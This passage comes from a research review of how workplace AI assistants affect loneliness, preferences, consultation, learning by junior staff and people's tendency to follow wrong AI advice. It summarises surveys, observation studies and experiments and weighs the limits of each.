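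How often researchers should survey people depends on how quickly the feeling they are studying changes. A daily diary could detect loneliness after eight hours with an AI assistant, but it might miss a friendship that fades over a year. To separate the effects of AI from those of deadlines and other changing conditions, researchers could also ask about workload or randomly choose which days people work without AI.

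Researchers could also survey whole teams. At the insurance company, the analyst might say she gets on well with the claims department, while her colleague there says he has not heard from her since spring.

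## What workers want, what developers build, and having a say

Surveys about loneliness, trust and engagement show how people feel about the AI they already have at work. Other researchers have asked workers what they would rather have. The answers are relevant to felt fit, because few employees helped design the assistants they use.

### Where workers and developers disagree

Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, compared what workers want from AI with what developers intend to build. They recruited 202 US workers and 197 developers through a website for paid research participants. The workers rated tasks they knew well, and the developers rated the same tasks. Both groups described the ideal AI system for each task on five-point scales between two contrasting traits, such as straightforward and polite.

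The human ratings covered 171 tasks in 22 occupations. To include more jobs, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o rate 10,131 tasks while imitating workers and developers. The table shows where the two groups differed most, and also includes personalisation, on which they agreed.

| Workers preferred | Developers preferred | Average gap (points) | Sectors with a clear gap, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
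| Straightforward | Polite | 1.62 | 16 |
| Tolerant | Strict | 0.89 | 5 |
| Practical | Imaginative | 0.85 | 2 |
| Flexible | Determined | 0.74 | 9 |
| Personalised | Personalised | no clear gap | 0 |

These averages cover only the sectors where the gap was statistically significant and at least half a point, so they overstate how much the groups disagree about work in general. The gap on strictness was widest in community and social services, education and management, where people often have to make exceptions, such as accepting late coursework. The gap on imagination appears to come from factory production and transport, so it is weak evidence about knowledge work.

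The gap on politeness is the most convincing. It appeared in nearly every sector and matches complaints from users, such as the blind programmer who found an assistant's default settings far too chatty. However, workers had to choose between polite and straightforward on the scale, and the two are not opposites. A colleague can politely tell you that your figures are wrong. Workers who chose "straightforward" may have been objecting to long-windedness rather than good manners.

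The developers also may not be the people who decide how office assistants behave. Most worked in software, data, IT infrastructure or machine learning, and none were recruited as managers. Product managers and company policy probably have more influence over an assistant's tone. The survey recorded what developers said they would build, which may differ from what their products do.

### The weakness of simulated ratings

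The gaps in the table come from GPT-4o's ratings, because the human ratings covered only 12 sectors. GPT-4o's ratings differed from those of human workers by 1.1 points on average and from those of human developers by 1.3 points. These differences are large on a five-point scale, but the human raters differed from one another almost as much.

Ranjit and colleagues also report that adding GPT-4o's ratings of workers' views to the human ones raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.63 to 0.74. Most of that rise had little to do with understanding the tasks, because agreement still rose by about three-quarters as much when the researchers shuffled GPT-4o's ratings so that they no longer matched the tasks. For developers' views, the shuffled ratings raised agreement by just over a third as much as the unshuffled ones.

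The comparison that used only human ratings is a better check. It showed nearly the same gap on politeness and a similar ranking of the other traits, so the preference for straightforward AI does not depend on the simulation. The differences between sectors are less certain, since GPT-4o's ratings may partly reflect stereotypes about how teachers or engineers think. The researchers acknowledge that in some sectors these ratings were more uniform and optimistic than people's.

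### Enjoyable tasks and exposure to AI

The workers also rated how each task felt to do. Ranjit and colleagues compared these ratings, again extended with GPT-4o, to a patent-based index that estimates which tasks AI could do or greatly speed up. Tasks more exposed to AI scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom to decide how to do the work. Less exposed tasks depended more on noticing emotions, meeting in person and building relationships.

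If this is right, AI may reach some of the work people most enjoy before it reaches the tedious work. But the researchers counted differences as small as 0.1 points, and the result for creativity did not hold up when they used only human ratings. Exposure also includes tasks in which AI helps and the person stays in charge. An art director who gets ten rough layouts from AI may enjoy choosing among them or may miss drawing the first one.

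The finding that AI is less likely to be used for relationship work is also less reassuring than it seems, because a list of tasks leaves out informal contact, such as the insurance analyst's visits to the claims department.

### What people want from colleagues and from AI

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) reports Microsoft employees' views on human and AI co-workers. The researchers drew up a list of 75 qualities from 22 interviews. In July and August 2026, 1,534 employees each rated about half the list from 1 (detrimental) to 5 (essential), 732 of them for a human co-worker and 802 for an AI.

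The researchers then grouped qualities with similar ratings into 11 kinds of co-worker that people want. These are not types of respondent, since one person could value several kinds.

| Kind of co-worker | Main qualities | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Pair of Hands | Skilled, sound judgment, follows through | 4.23 | 4.43 |
| Fair Dealer | Honest, reliable, fair-minded | 4.27 | 4.32 |
| Craftsperson | Thorough, safe, open to challenge | 4.21 | 4.34 |
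| Explorer | Curious, respectful, keeps learning | 4.36 | 4.18 |
| Stand-Up Colleague | Takes responsibility, shares credit | 4.29 | 3.82 |
| Perseverer | Stays with the work and owns the result | 4.28 | 3.91 |
| Navigator | Shows progress, sources and uncertainty | 3.91 | 4.23 |
| Straight Talker | Knowledgeable, available, does not flatter | 3.98 | 4.35 |
| Glue | Caring, encouraging, brings people together | 3.89 | 3.58 |
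| Satisficer | Pragmatic, knows when work is good enough | 3.82 | 3.58 |
| Room-Maker | Anticipates needs, leaves room for others | 3.87 | 3.86 |

People wanted skill, honesty and thoroughness from both humans and AI. For humans, they put more weight on taking responsibility and sharing credit, and for AI, on showing sources, admitting uncertainty and disagreeing when necessary. "I don't need a lap dog or yes man!" one wrote. This supports the preference for straightforward AI, and these respondents didn't have to choose between candour and politeness.

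Respondents disagreed most about warmth. For 12 of the 15 qualities in the Glue group, more than a tenth of respondents considered the quality unimportant or harmful in an AI. Some liked an assistant that did not judge them, while others worried that artificial care would displace real care. Even so, the Glue qualities averaged between "somewhat" and "very" important for AI, so most people did not want a cold assistant.

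When respondents divided 100 points between getting work done and treating people well, they gave work an average of 54 points for a human co-worker and 73 for an AI. People who got more help from AI placed slightly more value on human colleagues who coordinated and cared for others. Respondents still seem to look to people for belonging, although they rated care and encouragement below skill and honesty even in humans.

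Preferences varied with people's jobs and ways of working. Customer-facing staff wanted more warmth from AI than software engineers did, and so did people who already felt that AI was like a co-worker. But all the characteristics the researchers measured predicted the ratings poorly, so an employer could not use someone's job title to choose an assistant that suits them.

Personalisation might help, but it depends on personal information that workers may not want to share. One interviewee wanted an AI to know them well enough to respond with compassion, yet did not trust it with the information it would need. Ranjit's survey found that workers and developers both favour personalised systems, but this does not establish how much data workers are willing to give up for them.

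Microsoft sells AI assistants, and about 70% of the respondents used AI several times a day. Only about one in ten invited employees replied. Workers elsewhere might have more doubts about having an AI co-worker at all. The survey also measured what people say they value, but they may behave differently when an assistant flatters them about their work.

### Etiquette for passing on work

Choudhuri and colleagues also asked what counts as good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches you. Of the 991 people who gave usable answers, 64% said the sender should read and check the work before passing it on, and 22% said the sender should understand it well enough to explain it. About 17% objected to colleagues who accept an AI's answer without questioning it. These figures count only people who raised a point unprompted, so more would probably agree if asked.

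Nearly a fifth complained about senders who save time by leaving the checking or editing to the reader. One person wrote a document, and a colleague summarised it with AI and then asked them whether the summary was correct. The miners on the divided coal face were paid for the extra work that others left them, but an office worker who fixes a colleague's report usually just loses time.

People disagreed about whether senders should disclose AI use. About 12% wanted senders to say whether and how much they had used it, while 5% saw no need for this or thought the real lapse was not using AI. Some thought good AI use should be undetectable. Disclosure helps readers decide what to check, but experiments on how people judge AI users suggest that it lowers others' respect for the sender. Adding a note that asks the reader to verify everything does not solve the problem, because some recipients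 resented such notes as an attempt to hand them the sender's job.

About 6% objected to colleagues using AI to write personal messages, such as a retirement note, or to evaluate co-workers without their knowledge. A retirement note matters partly because someone took the time to write it, so one written by AI may be worth less even if the writing is better.

Choudhuri and colleagues propose attaching a short summary to AI-supported work of what the AI contributed, who checked what and what remains uncertain. They did not test the idea. The summary could save readers time, but it could also become another form that senders have AI fill in.

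### Consultation and works councils

People may know what workers want and still not act on it. Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, suppliers and technical teams usually decide which tasks to give to AI and how.

Having a say could improve felt fit in two ways. Workers could persuade their employer to choose or adapt a system that suits them better, such as a less chatty assistant for the insurance analyst. Or the system could stay the same but seem more like theirs because someone asked them first.

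*Making Artificial Intelligence Work at Work* (Gemmano, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 168 Italian white-collar employees who used AI. They answered seven questions about how far their employers had informed, consulted and trained staff when introducing it. For each extra point on this six-point scale, employees on average reported about 0.32 points more job satisfaction (out of six) and rated their own performance about 0.14 points higher (out of five). Finding the work more meaningful accounted for about half of the link with satisfaction.

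The survey measured consultation together with information and training, so it can't show whether having a say made the difference. One question was whether employees had heard the main reasons for introducing AI, but an employer can explain its reasons without letting anyone influence the decision. Satisfied employees may also remember their employer as more open. The researchers surveyed each person only once and did not draw a random sample.

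The link through meaningful work was strongest among people who already viewed AI favourably. Among those who viewed it least favourably, it could be due to chance. Consultation may therefore do least for the people an employer most needs to win over, though the sample was too small to be sure.

In Germany, many employees have a formal say through a works council, an elected body with legal rights to information and consultation. In 2025, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack surveyed managers at 440 German companies with works councils, and council members at 233 of them (*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, 2026). Some 53% of councils took part in introducing new technology, but only 35% took part in planning it. Employees' own involvement was similar, at 49% and 32%.

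In the first wave of the survey, in 2024, employees accepted AI more readily where they and their councils were more involved. Involvement did not clearly change after that, but the share of managers who reported high acceptance rose from 15% to 25%, and the share of council members from 28% to 40%. Growing familiarity with AI explains that increase better than participation does.

Managers and council members also judged acceptance on employees' behalf, and a council that had helped introduce a system might want to believe that staff liked it. Every company in the survey had a works council, so there was no comparison with companies that had none.

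Better comparisons may come from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project, which runs until September 2028. Its researchers are combining company records with employer surveys to study how worker representation affects the kind of AI firms adopt. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares how works councils at three German technology companies have tried to influence AI. Three cases can help explain how councils gain influence, but they can't establish how much that influence changes employees' experience.

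### Co-design

In co-design, researchers or developers design a system with its future users. The studies are usually small. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management, each of whom also took part in a co-design session. Such sessions can reveal needs that questionnaires don't cover, but they can't show that people who helped design a system find it a better fit than people who did not.

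*The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026) draws on online workshops in which designers of websites and apps discussed whether to adopt AI at work. Private interviews followed, because people might not speak openly in a group about colleagues or pressure from their employer. Staff may also hold back if their employer consults them only in meetings.

A fairer test of co-design would randomly assign similar teams to three groups. The first would help adapt an assistant, the second would receive the same adapted assistant without being consulted, and the third would receive the standard version. Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of the adaptation, and comparing the first and second would show what taking part added. Researchers could then ask users whether the assistant seemed made for people like them, as in the promotion experiment.

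### Freedom in everyday use

Workers with no say in which system their employer buys may still have a say in how they use it. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality*, an older study of frontline workers, included call-centre agents in India whose software suggested what to do during a call. Some employers let agents decide whether to follow the suggestions, while others expected them to comply. Agents in both groups had seen the software make mistakes, but those who could overrule it felt more in control of the service they gave.

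The employers may have differed in other ways, since a company that trusts its staff to ignore a prompt probably trusts them in other matters too. Still, the comparison suggests that the same kind of software can feel quite different under different rules.

The study also covered data annotators in sub-Saharan Africa who tested new software and gave feedback on it. Their employer did not hold them to strict targets but still let them earn bonuses for speed and accuracy. Without such an arrangement, giving feedback can cost workers money, and those under the most pressure will have the least time to take part.

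In office work, people with more freedom are also more likely to use AI. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of one organisation. The odds of using AI were higher for employees whose jobs required a wider range of skills (an odds ratio of 1.37, where 1 would mean no link) and for those with more autonomy over how they worked (1.22).

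This may be because varied work offers more uses for an assistant and autonomy lets people experiment. But seniority could explain part of the result, because directors had more varied work and more autonomy than analysts, and the statistical model did not account for job level. The model included eight factors but explained little of the difference between users and non-users.

Autonomy was also not clearly linked to how often or how long people had used AI. Employees who felt that AI reduced their control were slightly more likely to use it, perhaps because their employer expected them to. A worker's use of AI is therefore a poor sign that it fits them, as it was for the blind programmers.

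Reich and colleagues conclude that training and encouragement may not be enough if a job leaves workers little room to try AI. That is plausible, but it would take an experiment to show that giving people more autonomy makes them use AI more, let alone that it makes AI suit them better.

### Doubts about participation

Companies that consult their staff may already have had better managers and more trust. Within a company, the employees who volunteer for a pilot or a working group are often those who already like AI. If they are later happier with the system than their colleagues, the consultation may not be the reason.

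Consultation can also be a formality. In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey, only 37% of council members at companies using AI said management had given them enough information to understand it, up from 25% the year before. Many councils may therefore be advising on systems they do not understand. And if a council joins at the introduction stage, the employer may already have made the important choices.

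Even informed workers may not choose the system that serves them best. The personality-pairing experiment suggested that people can't easily tell which assistant they work best with, so an employer that let staff vote on a system would also need to test the options on real tasks.

A vote could also overlook small groups, such as blind programmers, so employers would have to seek them out separately. The Microsoft results suggest that people without special needs also disagree a good deal.

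### Why employers choose standard systems

Security is one of the strongest reasons for employers to give everyone the same assistant, even if it suits some people badly. A single approved system is easier to protect than dozens that employees have chosen. In Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's survey, managers named data protection and data quality as their greatest challenges with AI.

Employees may choose their own AI tools whatever their employer provides. More than half of employees in Germany use AI at work, mostly in ways their employers did not introduce, according to ZEW's *Employees Use AI*, a summary of a survey for the German labour ministry. If an employer picks a secure but unpopular assistant, staff may paste confidential documents into a different one.

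A standard system also saves money on purchasing, training and support. Only a minority of the German managers described choosing, adapting or financing AI as difficult, but that may be because they bought standard products. Their answers therefore do not show that tailoring would be cheap. An employer might also have to repeat the tailoring whenever the supplier changes the model.

Consultation also takes time. The law firm Covington warns employers in *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) that council rights may significantly affect project timelines. Krzywdzinski concedes in heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* that consultation can slow a rollout, but considers the time worthwhile. Whether it is depends on what the employer would otherwise get wrong. A delay of several months is easy to justify if staff would have refused to use the original system, but hard to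 justify if they would have been content with it.

Adjustable settings could meet some workers' needs without a separate system for each worker. Ranjit and colleagues suggest making short, straightforward answers the default and letting users ask for more detail or politeness. This would let the insurance analyst adjust her assistant's tone, but her office would still have to decide when she should ask the claims department instead.

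## Interviews and workplace observation: how people adapt to AI

Most people cannot redesign the AI tools they use at work, so they adapt by finding workarounds, doing extra checking that nobody records and changing whom they ask for help. Questionnaires can easily miss these changes, but researchers who spend months in a workplace are more likely to notice them.

### Radiologists who disagreed with AI

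In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours observing, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews.

Three departments used AI: one to look for lung cancer on CT scans, one to look for breast cancer on mammograms, and one to estimate the maturity of children's bones from hand X-rays. In each department, radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI result. The tools marked a spot or gave an age without any explanation. In most of the cases the researchers saw, the AI result differed from the radiologist's opinion.

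Radiologists in all three departments opened the AI results and had similarly positive attitudes to new technology, so a survey of use or attitudes would have found little difference between the departments. The researchers learned by watching the radiologists work that the lung specialists regularly changed their minds after seeing the AI result, while the others rarely did.

When the tool marked something a lung specialist had passed over, the specialist would zoom in, scroll through the neighbouring images, change the contrast and compare the scan with older ones. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". The tool could not answer questions, so the specialists tested its results against other evidence. One radiologist faced three unexpected marks, accepted two as nodules (small growths that may be cancer) and rejected the third.

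The breast specialists usually glanced at an unexpected mark from the AI and dismissed it. The bone-age specialists looked at the X-ray again and kept their first answer. The researchers describe people who don't question AI as either ignoring it or accepting it blindly, but nearly all their examples from these two departments show radiologists ignoring it. The study is therefore better evidence about ignored advice than about deference, which other researchers have tested by giving doctors wrong AI advice.

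Questioning the tool made the lung specialists more certain of their final judgment, even when they overruled the tool. The researchers had no long-term records of patients' health, so they couldn't show that the diagnoses became more accurate.

### Why only the lung specialists questioned the tool

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to question AI when it helps with the part of the job they find hardest. Lung specialists struggled most to find nodules among hundreds of similar white spots, and their tool pointed out possible ones. Breast specialists struggled most to decide whether an abnormality was dangerous, and unexplained marks did little to help them decide. Judging bone age had seemed fairly easy until the AI disagreed.

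Time and evidence also mattered. Each breast specialist saw over 100 patients a day, most for less than three minutes. Bone-age specialists had only one X-ray and a textbook of standard images at one-year intervals, so they had no good way to check an answer such as "11 years 8 months". The lung specialists had many more images to examine because they used CT scans.

The departments differed in all these ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered most. The breast specialists may also have been right to dismiss their tool, since in their experience it had raised false alarms for years.

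In all three departments, AI added time even to simple cases. An employer who buys AI to speed up work and then allows less time for each case may leave people too little time to question the AI.

Radiology tools have improved a lot since 2019. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, though the profession is still growing. But people still find it hard to combine their judgment with the AI's. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," says Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America. He and the physician Eric Topol want a clear division of work between AI and radiologists. That could give radiologists fewer conflicting opinions to reconcile, but also fewer chances to catch the AI's mistakes.

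### Who does the fitting

The hospital could have made at least one tool easier to question. The bone-age algorithm could produce maps showing which parts of an X-ray had most influenced its answer, but the hospital's version did not include them. Without the maps, radiologists could only argue about whether the algorithm was using the wrist.

Workers have to adjust to a tool when nobody has adapted it to their needs. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on AI in US social work, home health care and school teaching. It uses the term "patchwork" for the hidden effort workers put into making up for the gap between what a system is supposed to do and what it does. A manager who sees only the finished work may conclude that the system succeeded.

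Workers in these mostly female occupations seldom help design the systems and often cannot refuse to use them. When classroom technology disappoints, developers and school districts often blame teachers. Kawakami and colleagues chose to review fields in which they had worked with staff, and much of the research predates current AI assistants. Their review explains how patchwork can go unnoticed, but it can't show how common patchwork is in offices today.

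Adapting to a tool can also be worth the effort. One radiologist who had moved from a hospital without the lung tool called it "mission-critical". When the tool broke down one afternoon, another radiologist put her case aside and phoned a technician before reluctantly finishing without it. She said it occasionally found something real that she had overlooked. She had learned when the tool was useful, though she still read each scan herself first. The tool could not adapt to her in the same way, because US regulators do not let an approved medical system keep learning in use.

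In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026), a data analyst at a mental health charity describes a similar change. When she first asked ChatGPT for spreadsheet formulas, its quick answers amazed her and she assumed they were right, but some were wrong. She now decides what the result should look like before she asks, and rejects formulas she can see won't work. She and the radiologist knew their jobs well enough to recognise a bad answer, which newcomers often can't do.

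### What workers say about their needs

Frenzel-Piasentin and colleagues held separate focus groups for different industries. Participants said AI could make them more productive, but could also make them depend on it for thinking or feel they had lost skills. An average competence score would hide this mix of gains and losses.

*Generative AI and Psychological Need Satisfaction and Need Frustration at Work*, a thesis based on interviews with 12 Dutch knowledge workers, reports that their connection to colleagues was "redistributed rather than replaced". They took some everyday practical questions to AI but still relied on colleagues for deeper collaboration. That collaboration may become harder, though, between people who no longer have small reasons to talk, such as the insurance analyst and her colleague in claims.

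The Dutch workers also said they set limits on when to use AI, while admitting that its convenience could lead them to think less for themselves. Interviews can't show how often they kept to those limits.

### Learning from colleagues while hiding AI use

Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 knowledge workers in December 2024 and January 2025, in jobs ranging from law to architecture. All used generative AI at least weekly, and none worked for an organisation that banned it. Many had learned what AI could do from other people. One software engineer had not thought of trying Copilot for unit tests, which check small pieces of code, until he heard in a weekly meeting that it could write them.

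But participants also valued being able to remove the signs that they had used AI, and some removed them to avoid disapproval. A trainee solicitor kept quiet about using AI around older colleagues because she expected them to tell her to use books. Her caution fits the experiments in which people thought less of AI users.

Others removed signs of AI use to improve the work. A university lecturer avoided words such as "delves" and "underscores", which he had learned to look for in students' essays. People who could correct AI output until it no longer looked like AI sometimes took this as evidence of their expertise. AI use can therefore go unseen for reasons other than shame.

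Hiding AI use can also raise a person's status. A social media manager used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and did not tell her how he had done it. "She thought I was a genius," he said, and he was pleased that people could keep coming to him with problems. If he had told her, she might have learned to solve the next problem herself, but she might also have had less reason to contact him.

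A bid writer in the same study thought she could easily tell when colleagues had pasted in AI text, and she teased them about it. But she could know only about the cases she noticed. If skilful AI use goes unnoticed, colleagues will mostly see bad examples and may underestimate what the tools can do.

Some people who didn't mention using AI weren't trying to hide it. A professor said she didn't talk about AI any more than she talked about Google or Excel, and a software engineer said nobody cared how he got the job done. The charity's data analyst would have liked to explain her methods, but her colleagues only wanted the answer.

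Xia and colleagues recommend that employers encourage open discussion and reward people for sharing what they learn. They did not test this, and a few meetings may not be enough where people gain more from appearing to have done the work without help than from sharing what they know.

### When people take on more work

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months studying a US technology company with 200 employees. Ye regularly observed people at work and attended meetings, and the researchers conducted more than 40 interviews. In an interview with Laura Counts, Ye said that AI had made work more intense, often without managers asking for more.

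Employees took on tasks they would previously have left to someone else or not attempted. They also worked during what used to be breaks, sending the AI a request at lunch or in the evening when an idea occurred to them. They did more things at once, for example running an AI agent in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

People who take over one another's tasks may need each other less, and may become responsible for work they are less able to judge. If the insurance analyst starts using AI to write her own database queries, she no longer has to wait for the IT department, but nobody there will notice her mistakes.

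The employees said using AI was exciting in the moment, but when they looked back over their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. This could help explain why studies disagree about how AI affects people's mood. Researchers who question people straight after a task, as at Procter & Gamble, may record the excitement and miss strain that builds up over months.

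Ye also warned that extra effort can become the new standard. Once managers get used to faster work, an employee who returns to her old pace may seem to be falling behind. A survey limited to whether AI saved time on each task could show real savings but not that people had filled the time with more work.

The research covers one technology company and is still in progress. It included no similar company without AI for comparison, so the researchers can't rule out that new products or business pressure would have made people busier anyway.

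Ranganathan and Ye suggest planned pauses before major decisions, protected time for concentration and regular conversations with colleagues. These measures respond to the problems the researchers saw, but finding out whether the measures work would require comparing teams with and without them.

### A research sprint with private assistants

When everyone in a team produces more, the team may not have time to read it all. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, Sankaran and Banerjee (2026) gave three teams of four AI researchers 100 minutes to produce research papers. Participants could use Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked. An observer sat with each team and recorded what the team did with the AI's output.

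All three teams said they had too much material to read and combine. One person's assistant produced a summary full of unexplained acronyms, which teammates found hard to understand. In another team, people waited for colleagues to choose a dataset. One team wrote that "AI is multiplier for personal work not team work."

About half an hour in, one team decided not to use AI to design its experiment. Two teams later said they had kept going instead of checking quality. When asked what they would change, the teams said they wanted to work through the stages together instead of in parallel. Some also wanted a way to share their AI sessions, but none asked for a more powerful AI.

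The observers logged 33 uses of AI. Teams accepted the output once and modified it five times. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27 uses, but people may have judged the output privately, or the observers may have been too busy to record every decision. The observers logged fewer than three uses per participant, so they probably missed many others.

The sprint is better evidence of how a team can lose track of its own work than of whether AI made the research worse. Sankaran and Banerjee conclude in their full title that the research didn't work, but nobody graded the papers. No team worked without AI for comparison, and writing a paper in 100 minutes would strain any group. An AI system working alone produced a complete draft in the time left after the teams had settled on their questions, but nobody graded that either.

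The researchers propose tools that connect team members' AI sessions and require the team to review important results together. Chow's scenario experiment gives some reason to expect shared sessions to help. But shared sessions would also give everyone more to read, and too much reading was already the problem in the sprint.

### Who answers questions now

Software engineers were early users of AI agents, and their accounts suggest how other offices may change. Anthropic, which makes Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and conducted 53 interviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. It found that engineers now take many questions to Claude first rather than to colleagues. One engineer said that junior people asked questions less often and that it was sad to need colleagues less.

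Engineers with a question about code used to look for the person who wrote it. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, a manager explains that engineers are now advised to ask Claude instead. Claude has helped with all the team's code changes, so knowing who made a change is no longer enough. Asking Claude works if the code and its records contain the answer. If the reason for a decision was never written down and the author left the details to AI, nobody may be able to explain it.

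The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began to find work lonely because its members spent so much time with their AI agents, its engineering head told Fortune (2026). The team responded with hackathons and pair-programming lunches. She considered both successful and said she learned something every time she watched a colleague work. Anthropic's engineers use AI far more than most office workers, and their employer sells it, so their experience may not be typical. Still, a company promoting its product has little reason to invent a story about loneliness.

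### What newcomers may lose

Newcomers have traditionally learned by doing simple tasks, making mistakes and asking experienced colleagues for help. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) argue that AI is removing this way of learning in software engineering. In March 2026 they interviewed six senior engineers in South Korea and eight "juniors", students or recent graduates who had not started their careers.

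Senior engineers said they now used AI for routine coding, debugging and documentation that they would once have given to juniors. A startup founder had let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and noticed no effect on productivity. He doubted a junior could do anything better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription. But he also asked who would become the next senior, and said nobody had a solution. A firm that sees no loss of output in the months after cutting juniors may still take years to discover a shortage of experienced engineers.

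A senior engineer at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, with AI added. Yu and Moon suspect that formal training protects juniors in large firms. A comparison of one large firm and one startup is too small to establish that, but the difference suggests that employers have some choice in how AI affects juniors.

Students described a similar loss at university. One got the same grade in two related courses but felt he had learned much more in the one where he didn't rely on ChatGPT. In the other, he felt he had mainly become better at using ChatGPT. He had started using AI because classmates who used it were getting nearly perfect scores. Yu and Moon call this comparison nearly controlled, but it is one student's memory of two different courses, and he may have learned less in the ChatGPT course because he already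 knew some of the material.

*From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) provides better evidence about learning on the job than the study above, whose juniors had not yet started work. The researchers studied 20 US software engineers, ten of whom had at most a year of full-time experience. These juniors had 30 minutes to fix three faults in an unfamiliar program using Cursor, an AI coding tool. Five fixed all three, but none gave their own understanding of the program the top rating.

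Success did not always make the juniors feel competent. When the researchers praised one junior's speed, the junior replied that Cursor had done the work. Another recalled feeling "like a fraud" after using it at a hackathon. The focus groups described a similar gap between performance and mastery, which may matter more to people who have never done the job without AI.

Juniors liked that AI was always available as a mentor, and one admitted to messaging teammates less. Another said a human mentor had ended their time together by suggesting ChatGPT for further questions. But two juniors said AI gave them more time to discuss design with colleagues, and others still asked people why the company had built something a particular way.

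Feng and colleagues also had five senior engineers read the juniors' exchanges with Cursor. One senior noticed that a junior had kept asking for new fixes without reading the code, which might not have been clear from the finished program. The researchers therefore suggest that juniors explain their most important prompts when they submit work, so that seniors can correct their reasoning as well as their code. They have not tested whether juniors learn more this way. The explanations would also give seniors more to review, and one interviewee already worried about exhaustion from checking so much AI-generated code.

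## Experiments on deference: when people follow wrong advice

Experimenters can plant errors in an assistant's answers and count how often people follow the wrong advice. Interviews and workplace observation are poorly suited to measuring this.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice people follow, and underreliance as the share of right advice they reject. They need both rates, because a person who ignores the assistant altogether never follows wrong advice but also gets no benefit from right advice.

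Measuring how often people follow wrong advice can exaggerate the harm it does. If the insurance analyst would have made the same mistake without her assistant, the assistant did not cause it. Experimenters can ask people for an answer before showing the advice and count how many switch, or they can compare them with a group that gets no advice.

Augmentation and synergy compare results instead:

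augmentation = pair's score − person's score alone

synergy = pair's score − the better of the person's and the AI's scores alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in pictures. The first three columns show the share of correct answers, and the last two are in percentage points.

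| | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The AI helped people with both tasks, but on the hotel reviews they would have done even better by accepting every answer it gave. If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The pairs came close to that limit on birds but fell far short on reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

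### Results from 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

Pairs lost most when choosing between fixed options (−0.27). When creating something, such as a text or a picture, they gained on average (+0.19). With only 34 results, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is more reliable. One possible reason for the difference is that creative work includes routine parts that a person can leave to AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then made the final choice.

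Synergy also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. It was +0.46 where people were better and −0.54 where the AI was better. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answers, made no clear difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues say that using either the person or the AI alone would have been better on average. That is true of the scores, but an employer would have to know in advance which was better. Where nobody has measured this, keeping both may be a sensible precaution.

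### "Cognitive surrender"

Most of those experiments predate conversational assistants. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer to study one based on GPT-4o. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

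In the first experiment, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles in a laboratory. A third of them worked alone, and the others could consult the assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to others, and to explain each answer briefly.

People with access to the assistant consulted it on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones.

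The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence. The assistant's wrong answer was the mistake people are most likely to make anyway, and those who asked for help were probably the ones who were stuck. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because the assistant was made wrong at random. People consulted it on only about half the puzzles, so the drop when they did was probably closer to 27 points than 14.

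Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over part of a task, as people do with a calculator. But an answer that matches the AI's does not show how the person reached it, and some participants may have read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave also argue that AI has become a third mode of thinking, as influential as intuition and deliberation, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), but experiments with puzzles are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

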